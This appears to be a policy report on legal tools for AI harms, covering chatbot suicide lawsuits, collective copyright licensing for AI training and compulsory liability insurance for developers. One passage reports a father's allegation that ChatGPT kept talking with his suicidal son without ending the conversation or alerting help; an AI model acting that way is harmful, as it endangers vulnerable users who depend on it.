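| November 2025 | Character.AI stops under-18s from having open-ended conversations | Several families are suing, and California has passed a law on companion chatbots |
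| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits, from ChatGPT | The court has just coordinated the suits, and OpenAI says few people still use the model |

OpenAI cannot have worked out its August plans in the few hours after the Raines filed their suit. It may have been working on them already, or known that the suit and the press coverage were coming. Meta announced similar limits the same week, although nobody is known to have sued it over a suicide linked to its chatbots. This suggests that publicity and political pressure were enough to produce some changes.

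The opposite mistake is to give liability too little credit. Companies can act to prevent lawsuits they expect, so a change made before any suit may still be partly due to liability. Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers must have noticed that suit.

A better test would compare developers that families have sued with similar developers that they haven't, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues did for polluters. With so few developers, that comparison would be rough, and internal messages would be more useful. In the Bartz case, Anthropic's staff gave legal reasons for moving away from pirated books, and a trial might reveal whether OpenAI's staff discussed lawsuits when they planned the parental controls.

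California's evidence rules could discourage such improvements. Plaintiffs generally cannot use a company's later safety changes to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. But the California Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this protection does not cover strict product liability. If ChatGPT legally counts as a product, the families may be able to show jurors the parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible earlier. The court thought that a mass producer would improve its product anyway, because leaving it dangerous would lead to more injuries and lawsuits.

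The changes have not prevented further claims. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His father alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias wrote about killing himself. Parental controls work only if a parent links their account to the child's, and the Habibs had never worried about the technology.

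## Collective licensing

A collective licence sets the fee for using copyrighted works in advance, whereas class actions and coordinated lawsuits determine compensation after the harm has happened. One organisation, usually called a collecting society, sells permission to use all its members' works for a set fee and divides the money among them. A developer can then deal with one seller instead of millions of copyright owners, and the owners are paid without having to sue.

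Collective licensing works only for harms that someone could agree to in return for money, such as the copying of a novel. It does nothing for injuries or accidents, because nobody can sell a developer permission to give a suicidal teenager dangerous advice or to help someone start an epidemic. For AI developers, its main use is in copyright.

### One seller for many owners

A radio station may broadcast hundreds of songs a day, and each can have several owners. Finding and paying every owner separately would cost the station more than most songs are worth to it. Copyright Clearance Center, an American body that sells collective licences, uses this example in *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) to explain why collecting societies exist. A society pools the rights, collects the fees, monitors which works people use and pays the owners under fixed rules.

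Collective licences differ mainly in how they treat owners who never joined.

| Type | Whose works it includes | Can an owner refuse? | Who usually sets the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Owners who join the society | Yes, by staying out | The society and the user |
| Extended | Members, plus non-members with the same kind of work | Yes, by opting out | The society and the user, on everyone's behalf |
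| Compulsory | Every owner | No | A statute, a court or a public body |

Music societies divide royalties largely by counting plays. Language models have no equivalent measure, because nobody can reliably trace an answer to the works that shaped it. A society could instead pay by the word, but then a 100,000-word novel would earn 200 times as much as a 500-word news report, and a website full of machine-written filler might earn more than either.

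### Fees set by judges

The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) and Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) license songs for public performance, including on radio and online. Each sells a blanket licence that covers its whole catalogue for one fee. This is convenient, but thousands of competing songwriters then sell at a single price, which looks like price-fixing. The Justice Department sued both societies, and since 1941 they have operated under court orders called consent decrees. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat blanket licences as automatically illegal, because users wanted "unplanned, rapid, and indemnified access" to the music.

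Under the decrees, ASCAP and BMI must license anyone who applies and offer similar users similar terms. They cannot take exclusive rights, so a songwriter can still make her own deal. If a society and a user can't agree on a fee, a federal judge sets one. The user can play the music in the meantime but can't avoid paying by refusing every offer.

The judges look for comparable deals in the open market, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. In 2014 one judge ordered the internet radio service Pandora to pay ASCAP 1.85 percent of its revenue. A year later another judge in the same court set BMI's fee at 2.5 percent, although the two catalogues were similar in size. The main dispute was how much weight to give the higher rates that some large publishers had recently negotiated directly with Pandora.

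Streaming services need a licence to copy songs as well as one to perform them. A compulsory licence for copying has existed since 1909, but services had to use it song by song, and they often failed to find the owners. In late December 2017 the publisher Wixen sued Spotify for $1.6 billion, roughly the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 for each of more than 10,000 songs. Wixen filed before the new year because Congress was considering a bill that would bar statutory damages in suits filed from January 2018 onwards if the service met certain conditions.

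The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced song-by-song licensing with one blanket licence and created the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) to run it. A panel of three federal judges sets the fee, which starts from a little over 15 percent of a service's revenue, minus what the service pays for performances. Services also pay the MLC's running costs. In effect, Congress substituted a regular payment for a penalty that could have bankrupted a streaming company.

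In 2021 the services paid the MLC $424 million in older royalties whose owners they had not identified. Owners can claim their share, but the law lets the MLC eventually divide whatever remains among known publishers in proportion to market share. The largest publishers therefore gain when small songwriters fail to register.

A fee based on revenue also depends on what counts as revenue. In 2024 Spotify reclassified its main subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which qualified it for a lower song royalty. Billboard estimated the change would cost songwriters and publishers about $150 million in the first year. The MLC sued, and a judge dismissed the first version of its case in January 2025. An AI developer that sells one subscription for writing, coding and search would have even more freedom to classify its revenue in ways that lower the fee.

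### Owners who never joined

Under extended collective licensing, a society that represents enough copyright owners in a field negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to all other owners in that field. Non-members can claim payment on the same terms as members, or they can opt out. The system began in Sweden in the early 1960s. Users of copyrighted works pushed for it because a growing number of owners did not belong to a society, according to a lecture at Queen Mary University of London, *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024).

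The National Library of Norway has used such a licence to put nearly every book published in the country before 2001 online for readers in Norway. It pays a collecting society by the page, and any copyright owner can withdraw a book.

Opting out protects only owners who know about the licence. A 2012 French law let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months of the book appearing in a public database. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the European Court of Justice held the scheme incompatible with EU law because it did not ensure that authors heard about it. European law now lets member states create extended licences, but they must publicise the licences and make opting out easy.

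Google tried to get a similar result by settling a class action. It began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and authors and publishers sued the following year. Under the proposed settlement, Google would have paid $125 million and could have sold online access to millions of out-of-print books. Copyright owners would have received 63 percent of the revenue, and their books would have been included unless they withdrew them.

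Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal in March 2011 for several reasons:

- The lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books in future.
- Google would have gained rights over books whose owners nobody could find. Chin thought Congress should decide what happens to those books, not private companies.
- Copyright law requires a user to get permission, while the deal required owners to come forward to protect their rights.
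- Google would have had an effective monopoly over unclaimed books, as a reward for copying them without permission.
- The class members' interests conflicted. Academic authors, for example, often wanted free access more than royalties, and many foreign authors objected.

About 6,800 class members had opted out. Chin suggested that many of his concerns would disappear if the deal included only owners who chose to join, but the two sides never agreed to that. In 2013 he ruled that the scanning and the extracts were fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015, so Google owed the remaining plaintiffs nothing.

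A class settlement can resolve claims over past copying, as Bartz did for pirated books, but Chin's ruling makes it a risky way to license future use. Norway's library got further because the legislature had already settled the question that Chin said Congress should decide.

### When a fee deters

In 1984 the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished prices, which people pay to do something the law permits, from sanctions, which are imposed for doing something it forbids. A price should equal the harm to others, so that people go ahead only if the activity is worth more to them than the harm it does. A sanction is meant to stop the conduct, so it has to exceed the offender's gain, and its exact size matters less. The Bartz settlement worked more like a sanction, since it cost Anthropic about ten times what buying the books might have.

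A licence fee deters harmful training only if it reflects the harm. Suppose training on a novelist's books costs her $500 a year in lost sales and is worth $300 a year to the developer. If a licence for her books cost $500 a year, the developer would leave them out, which is the right result. A blanket licence for 1 percent of revenue would not have that effect, because the developer would pay the same whether or not it used her books.

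Charging every licensee the same rate is sensible for radio, since playing a song once more rarely hurts the songwriter and may help her. But a model's outputs can compete with the works it learned from, and the damage depends on what the model does. Even if the fee were high enough to cover all the harm to writers, a developer that discouraged users from generating imitation novels would pay the same rate as one that advertised the feature.

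A developer's expected liability also limits the fee for a voluntary licence. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance of owing $1.5 billion for a set of works will pay at most $150 million to remove that risk, plus whatever clean files and good relations are worth to it. Anything that lets developers escape liability, such as secret training data or owners who can't afford to sue, therefore lowers the price a collecting society can charge. Voluntary licensing saves both sides a great deal of trouble, but it cannot make up for weak enforcement.

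An infringer that owes only the ordinary licence fee when caught has little reason to buy a licence first. German courts have therefore long let GEMA, the country's music rights society, charge double its normal rate for live events that played music without a licence. Under the damages formula, double payment is enough to deter infringement only if GEMA catches at least half of the offenders. An AI company that trains on songs in secret may be much less likely to be caught than a dance hall that plays them without a licence.

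### The licences now on sale

GEMA introduced a licence for generative AI in September 2024. Under the terms in GEMA's *Two components*, a provider pays 30 percent of the net income from its generative AI, including subscription fees. If that income is very low, the provider pays a minimum that depends on how much music it generates. GEMA also wants a share of later earnings, for example when a shop plays AI-generated background music. It charges for output in the German market, wherever the model was trained.

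The licence fee reflects harm better than a flat fee would, since a company that generates more competing music generally pays more. GEMA sells a separate licence, PLAI, for tools that help musicians with tasks such as transcription and do not produce rival songs. But a fee of 30 percent of income suits a company that sells only music. If societies for books, news and pictures each charged a general-purpose developer the same share, the four licences, including the one for music, would cost 120 percent of its income.

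GEMA has sued companies that did not buy a licence. In November 2025 a Munich court largely upheld its claims against OpenAI over nine song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced in large part when given simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the court accepted claims for an injunction, information and damages. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the same court largely ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six songs, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). Suno must disclose related profits, but the court has not set any damages, and the judgment is not final.

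The Suno court also ruled on copying that took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence after about 30 pages on American law. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that one reason was that Suno had obtained the songs by getting around YouTube's download restrictions. The court compared the songs stored in the model to compressed MP3 files. Few songwriters could have paid for either case alone, but an organisation like GEMA that sues repeatedly can, and its lawsuits may deter developers more than the licence itself does.

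In the United Kingdom, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells a licence for training, adapting and supplying models with published text. In *AI Training Licensing for Businesses*, the agency promises to cover buyers against third-party infringement claims but lists no price. This licence differs from CLA's ordinary workplace licence, which since May 2025 has let employees use licensed works in prompts (Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025)).

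British publishers began signing up to a related scheme in March 2026. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* that AI companies will pay for access to an online store of the publishers' content. Tom West, who runs the non-profit behind the scheme, expects demand because websites are blocking crawlers and lawsuits are multiplying, but the store's builders had only begun talking to AI companies. West also said that many existing deals are confidential, which would make it hard for a judge to find comparable prices in the way the Pandora judges did.

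Other societies have launched licences, including Sweden's STIM for music and the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, but few large developers seem interested. APRA AMCOS, which represents songwriters in Australia, says no major AI platform has asked it for a licence in four years. An EU Council survey in 2025 found that such licensing was still rare, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). Developers prefer to deal directly with large copyright owners. The same post cites a British Film Institute count of more than 79 direct agreements between March 2023 and February 2025.

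### Proposals to make everyone pay

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025, advised Congress to let the licensing market develop. Most copyright owners who responded wanted to choose whether, how and to whom they license their works, so compulsory and extended licences had little support (Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025)). The Office would consider extended licences only for types of work where voluntary deals prove unworkable.

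India's government has gone furthest in the other direction. In December 2025 its industry department proposed a mandatory licence with these terms:

- Developers could train on any copyrighted work that they had accessed lawfully, and owners could not refuse.
- Developers would pay a royalty linked to their revenue, but only after they began selling the product.
- A new central body would collect the money, and owners would have to register their works to receive any.

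Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) called India's proposal probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government so far. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that the Indian government's committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared one by October.

In considering the news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI, the Delhi High Court reasoned that developing language models would not be economically viable if training required licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. That is a reason to avoid requiring thousands of separate licences, but it doesn't show that developers could not afford a single collective licence.

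Spain proposed an extended collective licence for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew it about two months later after authors' organisations objected. Developers would have had ten working days to stop using a work once its owner opted out. Kluwer Copyright Blog points out that the proposal did not explain how to do this for an already trained model, which may need complete retraining to remove a work's influence.

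EU law also complicates extended licensing because it already allows commercial text and data mining, which many people think includes AI training, unless the owner has reserved the right. On that reading, a national society can sell developers permission only for works whose owners have opted out. Those owners are the least likely to want their works in an extended licence, and they would have to opt out a second time to avoid it.

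In March 2026 the European Parliament called for voluntary collective agreements in each creative sector. It also wanted courts to presume that a developer had infringed copyright if it did not disclose enough about its training data. The resolution is not binding. If adopted into law, the presumption would probably deter unlicensed training more than the agreements would, because it would raise the expected cost of training without a licence. A committee of Britain's House of Lords also recommended stronger disclosure rules and a "licensing-first" approach that month, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026).

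Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (November 2026) proposes that any company selling access to a model trained on publicly available content pay a levy, set as a percentage of its EU revenue, into a single fund. Content owners could no longer opt out of training, but paywalled content would stay outside the scheme. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, and the rest to institutions such as libraries and museums. Open Future, a European think tank, consulted the developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs on the proposal. It appeals to them because they would get legal certainty and their larger American rivals would pay most of the levy.

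### One percent of a $17 billion quarter

If Anthropic paid 1 percent of its revenue for the works it trains on, it would owe $170 million on the $17 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026. A collecting society that spent 10 percent of that on running costs, roughly what ASCAP does, would have $153 million left for the copyright owners.

| Works sharing the money equally | Payment per work for the quarter |
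|---|---|
| 482,460, the number of books in the Bartz settlement | $317 |
| 10 million | $15.30 |
| 1 billion | $0.15 |

After ten quarters, the fee in the first row would match the Bartz payment of about $3,127 per book. In the last row, finding an owner would cost more than paying her, and training data includes a vast number of web pages, reviews and comments. Paying $10 a year for each of a billion works would cost $10 billion a year, about 15 percent of Anthropic's current annualized revenue.

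The most common objection to paying for training data is the cost. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the U.S. Copyright Office that anything more than negligible payments would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, warned that licensing might exclude all but the largest companies and still bring creators almost nothing.

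Tiny payments make the licence a poor way to compensate people, but they don't affect deterrence, because Anthropic would pay $170 million however many owners shared it. Few people would fill in a registration form for 15 cents, so under a system like India's much of the money could go unclaimed.

Authors might also receive less than the table suggests, because the fee goes first to whoever owns the rights. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, makes this point about licences in Europe, where the owner is often a publisher or record label.

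### If training is already lawful

Developers don't need to buy a licence for copying that the law already permits. In Bartz, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and Google's victory over the Authors Guild shows how quickly a plan to pay owners can disappear after such a ruling. If higher courts agree with Alsup, American collecting societies could still sell clean files, fresh material behind paywalls and protection against claims over outputs, but they could not expect much money for permission to train.

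In the Copyright Office's view, non-commercial research that does not reproduce works will probably be fair use, but copying from pirate sites to produce competing content probably won't be if licences are reasonably available. This gives collecting societies a reason to offer licences even when few developers buy them, because an available licence weakens a developer's fair use defence.

The law can impose a levy on copying even when that copying is legal. Many European countries already charge makers of recorders or storage devices a levy because people may legally make private copies at home. A compulsory licence must also satisfy the main copyright treaties, which allow only limited exceptions that do not unreasonably harm authors. Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that a licence narrow enough to meet this test would leave developers open to liability when a model reproduces the works it trained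 on, and that one broad enough to protect them would probably fail it.

### Whether fees favour the richest developers

A flat fee favours rich companies. A $50 million licence would equal half a year's revenue for a laboratory that earns $100 million a year, but Anthropic earns that much in less than seven hours. A fee of 1 percent of revenue would cost the smaller laboratory $1 million a year and Anthropic about $680 million. India's plan would also exempt start-ups from paying until they had something to sell. A minimum payment such as GEMA's, however, brings back some of the flat fee's disadvantage for small developers.

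The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that licensing will always be easier for companies with more money, but thought antitrust law was the better way to deal with that advantage. It also noted that computing power may cost small developers more than licences do.

A small developer that licenses all its training data may also end up with a worse model than competitors that do not. The Dutch project GPT-NL trains only on material that is free to use or that it has permission to use, and promises participating publishers half of its licence revenue. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright* says that benchmarks so far suggest the model cannot compete, so the publishers' half may be worth almost nothing. The large developers that earn most of the industry's revenue have no reason to make the same promise unless the law requires it.

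## Mandatory insurance

Some scholars propose compulsory liability insurance for accidents, because a licence fee works only for harms that someone can agree to in advance. To train or sell models, a developer would have to pay a yearly premium for a policy that compensates its victims up to a limit. Most American drivers, nuclear plant operators and owners of underground fuel tanks already have to carry insurance or show that they can pay.

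### How cover could restore deterrence

In the earlier worked example, a company with $4 billion in assets had a 1 percent chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. Under strict liability, it skipped a $30 million precaution that would have halved that chance. Suppose the law makes the company buy $10 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The premium is $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution now saves the company $20 million a year after its cost, so the company takes it.

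Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect companies, refuse to cover those that lack certain safeguards, and reject claims from those that broke the policy's terms. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives historical examples. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and American car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. After states made employers pay for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices were improving for other reasons too, so the insurers probably deserve only part of the credit.

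Mandatory insurance does much less to deter harms that victims never sue over, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect, not on the harm itself. A developer with a 10 percent chance of paying for a $100 million harm, as in the earlier example, would pay a premium based on the same 10 percent. Insurers also go to court often, so mandatory insurance could give a small developer better lawyers as well as a reason to be careful.

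### When the insurer cannot see how careful a company is

Insurance also creates moral hazard, because the insurer bears the loss. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) shows that compulsory cover can make companies less careful if insurers cannot observe care and so charge careful and careless companies the same premium.

The table applies this to a company with $8 billion in assets that faces the same accident. All costs are expected yearly costs.

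| Arrangement | Cost without the precaution | Cost with it | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $80 million | $70 million | Yes |
| $10 billion of cover, insurer checks | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |
| $10 billion of cover, insurer cannot check | $100 million | $130 million | No |
| Company pays the first $8 billion, insurer the last $2 billion and cannot check | $90 million | $80 million | Yes |

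If an insurer covers all of a company's liability but cannot check whether the company takes the precaution, a company that would have taken it without insurance will skip it. The insurer expects this and charges $100 million either way, so the precaution only adds to the company's costs. Insuring only the last $2 billion barely weakens the incentive to take the precaution, because the company still has its own $8 billion to lose.

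That design fails for a poorer company. If a company had $4 billion in assets and insurance for the remaining $6 billion of the loss, it would still skip the precaution if the insurer could not check, because the precaution would save it only $20 million on its own share of the loss. But because it would pay a $60 million premium on top of its own $40 million expected loss, it would go ahead only if the activity earned more than $100 million a year, compared with $40 million without insurance. Insurance can therefore limit how much of a risky activity takes place even when it does not make companies more careful.

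Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a simpler rule that lets a company operate only if it has enough assets of its own. If insurers can observe how much care a company takes, compulsory insurance is better. If they can't, the asset rule may be better because it doesn't change the incentives of the companies that meet it. Either rule can exclude companies whose work is worth the risk. For example, a start-up might have a valuable product but no revenue yet to pay the premium.

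He also thinks such rules tend to do harm when a company's victims are its own customers, who can consider the risk when deciding what to buy. This is an argument for limiting any AI insurance mandate to harms suffered by people who aren't the developer's customers.

Insurers that cannot observe a policyholder's precautions can partly preserve the incentive to take them by leaving some of the loss uncovered. In Shavell's earlier article *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 to 7 percent. A policyholder with full cover has no reason to take the precaution and pays a $10,000 premium. With $60,000 of cover, he would bear the last $40,000 himself, so the precaution saves him an expected $1,200 and he takes it. The insurer can anticipate this and charge only $4,200, or 7 percent of $60,000.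 This works only if the policyholder can pay the uncovered part, as the largest AI developers could for most accidents.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Texas provides one of the best tests of whether compulsory cover improves safety. A company that stops using an oil well is supposed to plug it so that oil and salt water do not leak into groundwater. But many small drillers went out of business and left the state to pay for the plugging. In June 2001 the legislature required every driller to provide financial security, usually a bond, under which a financial company promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the driller fails to clean up. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* gives the amount as $25,000 for companies with up to ten wells and $250,000 for companies with 100 or more.

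Drillers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare companies that already had bonds with others that did not yet need them. His online appendix reports these changes:

- In the smallest fifth of companies, with revenue below about $27,000 a year, the share leaving the industry rose from 10 percent in 2000 to 28 percent in 2002. In the largest fifth it rose only from 5 to 7 percent.
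- Production by the smaller 80 percent of companies fell by about 5 percent once they had to have bonds.
- Companies that left the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month in total. Afterwards they abandoned about three.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter.
- Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of drilling rigs.

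The estimates for departures and abandoned wells are the most convincing, because both changed sharply when the rule took effect. The blowout figure compares the whole state before and after the law, so other changes could have contributed to the fall. Using Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower found a fall of 51 percent.

Much of the improvement came from companies with the worst environmental records leaving the market and larger companies with better records taking over most of the drilling, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Large drillers' own violations hardly changed. A similar insurance requirement for AI might therefore push out some reckless small laboratories but have little effect on Google or Anthropic, which can already pay for ordinary accidents.

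The bonds were also too small. In May 2025, nearly 8,900 Texas wells had no owner able to plug them, and at least eight had burst with salt water since the previous October (Texas Tribune, 2025). *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average actual cost of plugging abandoned wells in 11 of the 13 states it studied.

### Fuel tanks and cars

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can rust and contaminate drinking water. Federal law requires most tank owners to show that they could pay $500,000 or $1 million for a leak. Many states set up public funds that met this requirement for owners and charged them all the same, whether their tanks were new or about to fail. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the mid-1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for old and badly protected tanks.

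Michigan stopped covering leaks from underground fuel tanks through a state fund, and tank owners had to buy private insurance instead. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared Michigan with nearby states that kept their funds. They estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, mainly because owners replaced or closed risky tanks. The avoided damage was worth more than $400 million. Owners had to have cover both before and after the switch, so the gain came from pricing it according to risk.

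Car insurance gives a less encouraging result. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory. They estimated that each one-point fall in the percentage of drivers without insurance raised traffic deaths by about 2 percent. By that estimate, insuring another 10 percent of drivers would raise deaths by about a fifth, which seems implausibly large. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because insurers in those years knew a driver's age and accident record but not how fast the driver drove.

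An inspector can establish a tank's age and construction in one visit, but a driver's care changes from minute to minute. An insurer could easily measure an AI developer's computing power, revenue and number of users. It could also red-team the model, which means attacking it to see whether its safeguards hold. But, like a court, it would struggle to judge how thoroughly the developer's staff had looked for dangerous behaviour in the model.

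### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s American utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers had no record of accidents to base a price on. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, limited the industry's total liability and committed the government to covering losses that private insurers would not. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a second layer of cover that the industry pays for.

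| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Charges collected after an accident | The operators of all the country's large reactors | About $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The policy and the charges pay the victims whichever supplier or contractor made the mistake, so the victims do not have to work out which company to sue. Victims of an AI agent would often have to work that out. The charges collected after an accident resemble the shared liability that Friedman proposes for AI developers.

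Trout considers nuclear power the strongest example of insurers improving safety. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for poor results. Its ratings of individual plants agree fairly well with the government regulator's reports. In 1981 researchers inferred from premiums that insurers assumed about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government study had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' figure was closer.

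Insurers usually charge extra for risks they do not understand, so the figure of one in 400 may partly reflect caution rather than skill at estimating risk. That caution was still useful because it made operators pay for a danger that the official estimate had understated.

It is harder to tell how much safer insurance made the plants. Serious incidents have become far rarer, but a federal regulator that could close plants was inspecting them throughout. The insurers also have relatively little at stake, since their maximum cover is not much larger after inflation than it was in 1957. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, which is well over $100 billion and several times the compensation available under Price-Anderson. Reactors are also easier to insure than AI models in one respect, because a plant keeps much the same design for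 decades, while a developer may replace its main model several times a year.

### Why sceptics point to cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, may be a better guide to insuring AI than nuclear insurance is, since the technology changes quickly and many insurers compete. In a 2025 article, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff use the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers are unlikely to make AI safer.

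Their main objection is that premiums might not reward safety. Cyber insurers long relied on questionnaires that customers filled in once a year, and they set premiums largely by a company's size and industry, so a company that improved its security might save little. An AI insurer could likewise end up charging by revenue and type of customer.

Another objection is that an insurer can reduce its payouts without reducing the harm. After some breaches, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from giving their findings to the hacked company, because a written report might become evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

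Competition can also discourage insurers from making customers safer, a problem Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham described in 2022 in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. If an insurer spends $5 million helping a customer become safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium and win its business. Insurers competing for a new market may also charge too little and put off assessing the risk until they have collected data.

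Trout replies that cyber insurance has remained profitable through several large attacks. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of that year's premiums in claims and related costs. They usually aim for 40 to 60 percent. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames mostly on the pandemic, when millions of people began working from home on poorly protected systems.

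Profits show that insurers charge enough in total, but not that careful customers pay less than careless ones. Trout accepts this, and notes that insurers protected themselves with low limits and long lists of exclusions, so part of the profit reflects losses they left to others. His better evidence is that many insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

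Even a crude premium, such as one that rises with a developer's computing power or number of users, could do some good by giving the developer a reason to grow more slowly, as in the example of the $4 billion company whose insurer could not check its care. But, like Friedman's formula, such a premium would reflect the developer's size better than how careful it is.

### What AI developers can buy

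Developers and their customers have mostly relied on ordinary business policies written without AI in mind. A professional liability policy might pay if an AI agent gave a client false information, and a general liability policy might pay if a model in a physical product injured someone. Brokers expected these policies to cover most of the small losses seen by 2025. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI.

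Silent cover, where a policy covers AI harms without mentioning AI, is becoming less common. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest lets a general liability insurer refuse claims for injury, property damage or offences such as defamation if they arose from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

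Most of these exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, but they affect developers too. A hospital that cannot insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may ask the developer to agree to pay for them, or may not buy the chatbot. Either response would give developers a commercial reason to make their products more reliable.

AI developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, although another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than three days of OpenAI's current revenue. The company had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and creating a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Anthropic was using its own funds towards its $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

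Specialist companies such as Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are trying to fill the gap. They mostly serve businesses that sell or use AI products and want to reassure their customers. Existing policies provide little cover against a catastrophe, because nearly all of them exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout for any single incident.

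Disputes over what an insurance policy excludes can take years to settle. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers after the NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments blamed on Russia. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. American courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. If a hostile government used an AI model to help plan an attack on a power grid, insurers would probably dispute coverage on the same grounds.

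In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, coming close to endorsing a general mandate. Its plan was not aimed at catastrophes, since it would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its AI Liability Directive, which it later abandoned. California's SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance either.

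### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares a mandate he expects to fail with one he thinks could work. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance but did not fund the paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded it.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
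| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes only |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named risks, such as biological weapons and infrastructure failure |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Only insurers with high financial ratings, and no captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete, charge too little and wait to learn the real risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes wherever they could. The largest developers would buy policies from their own captive insurers. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it is controlled by the developer it is supposed to supervise.

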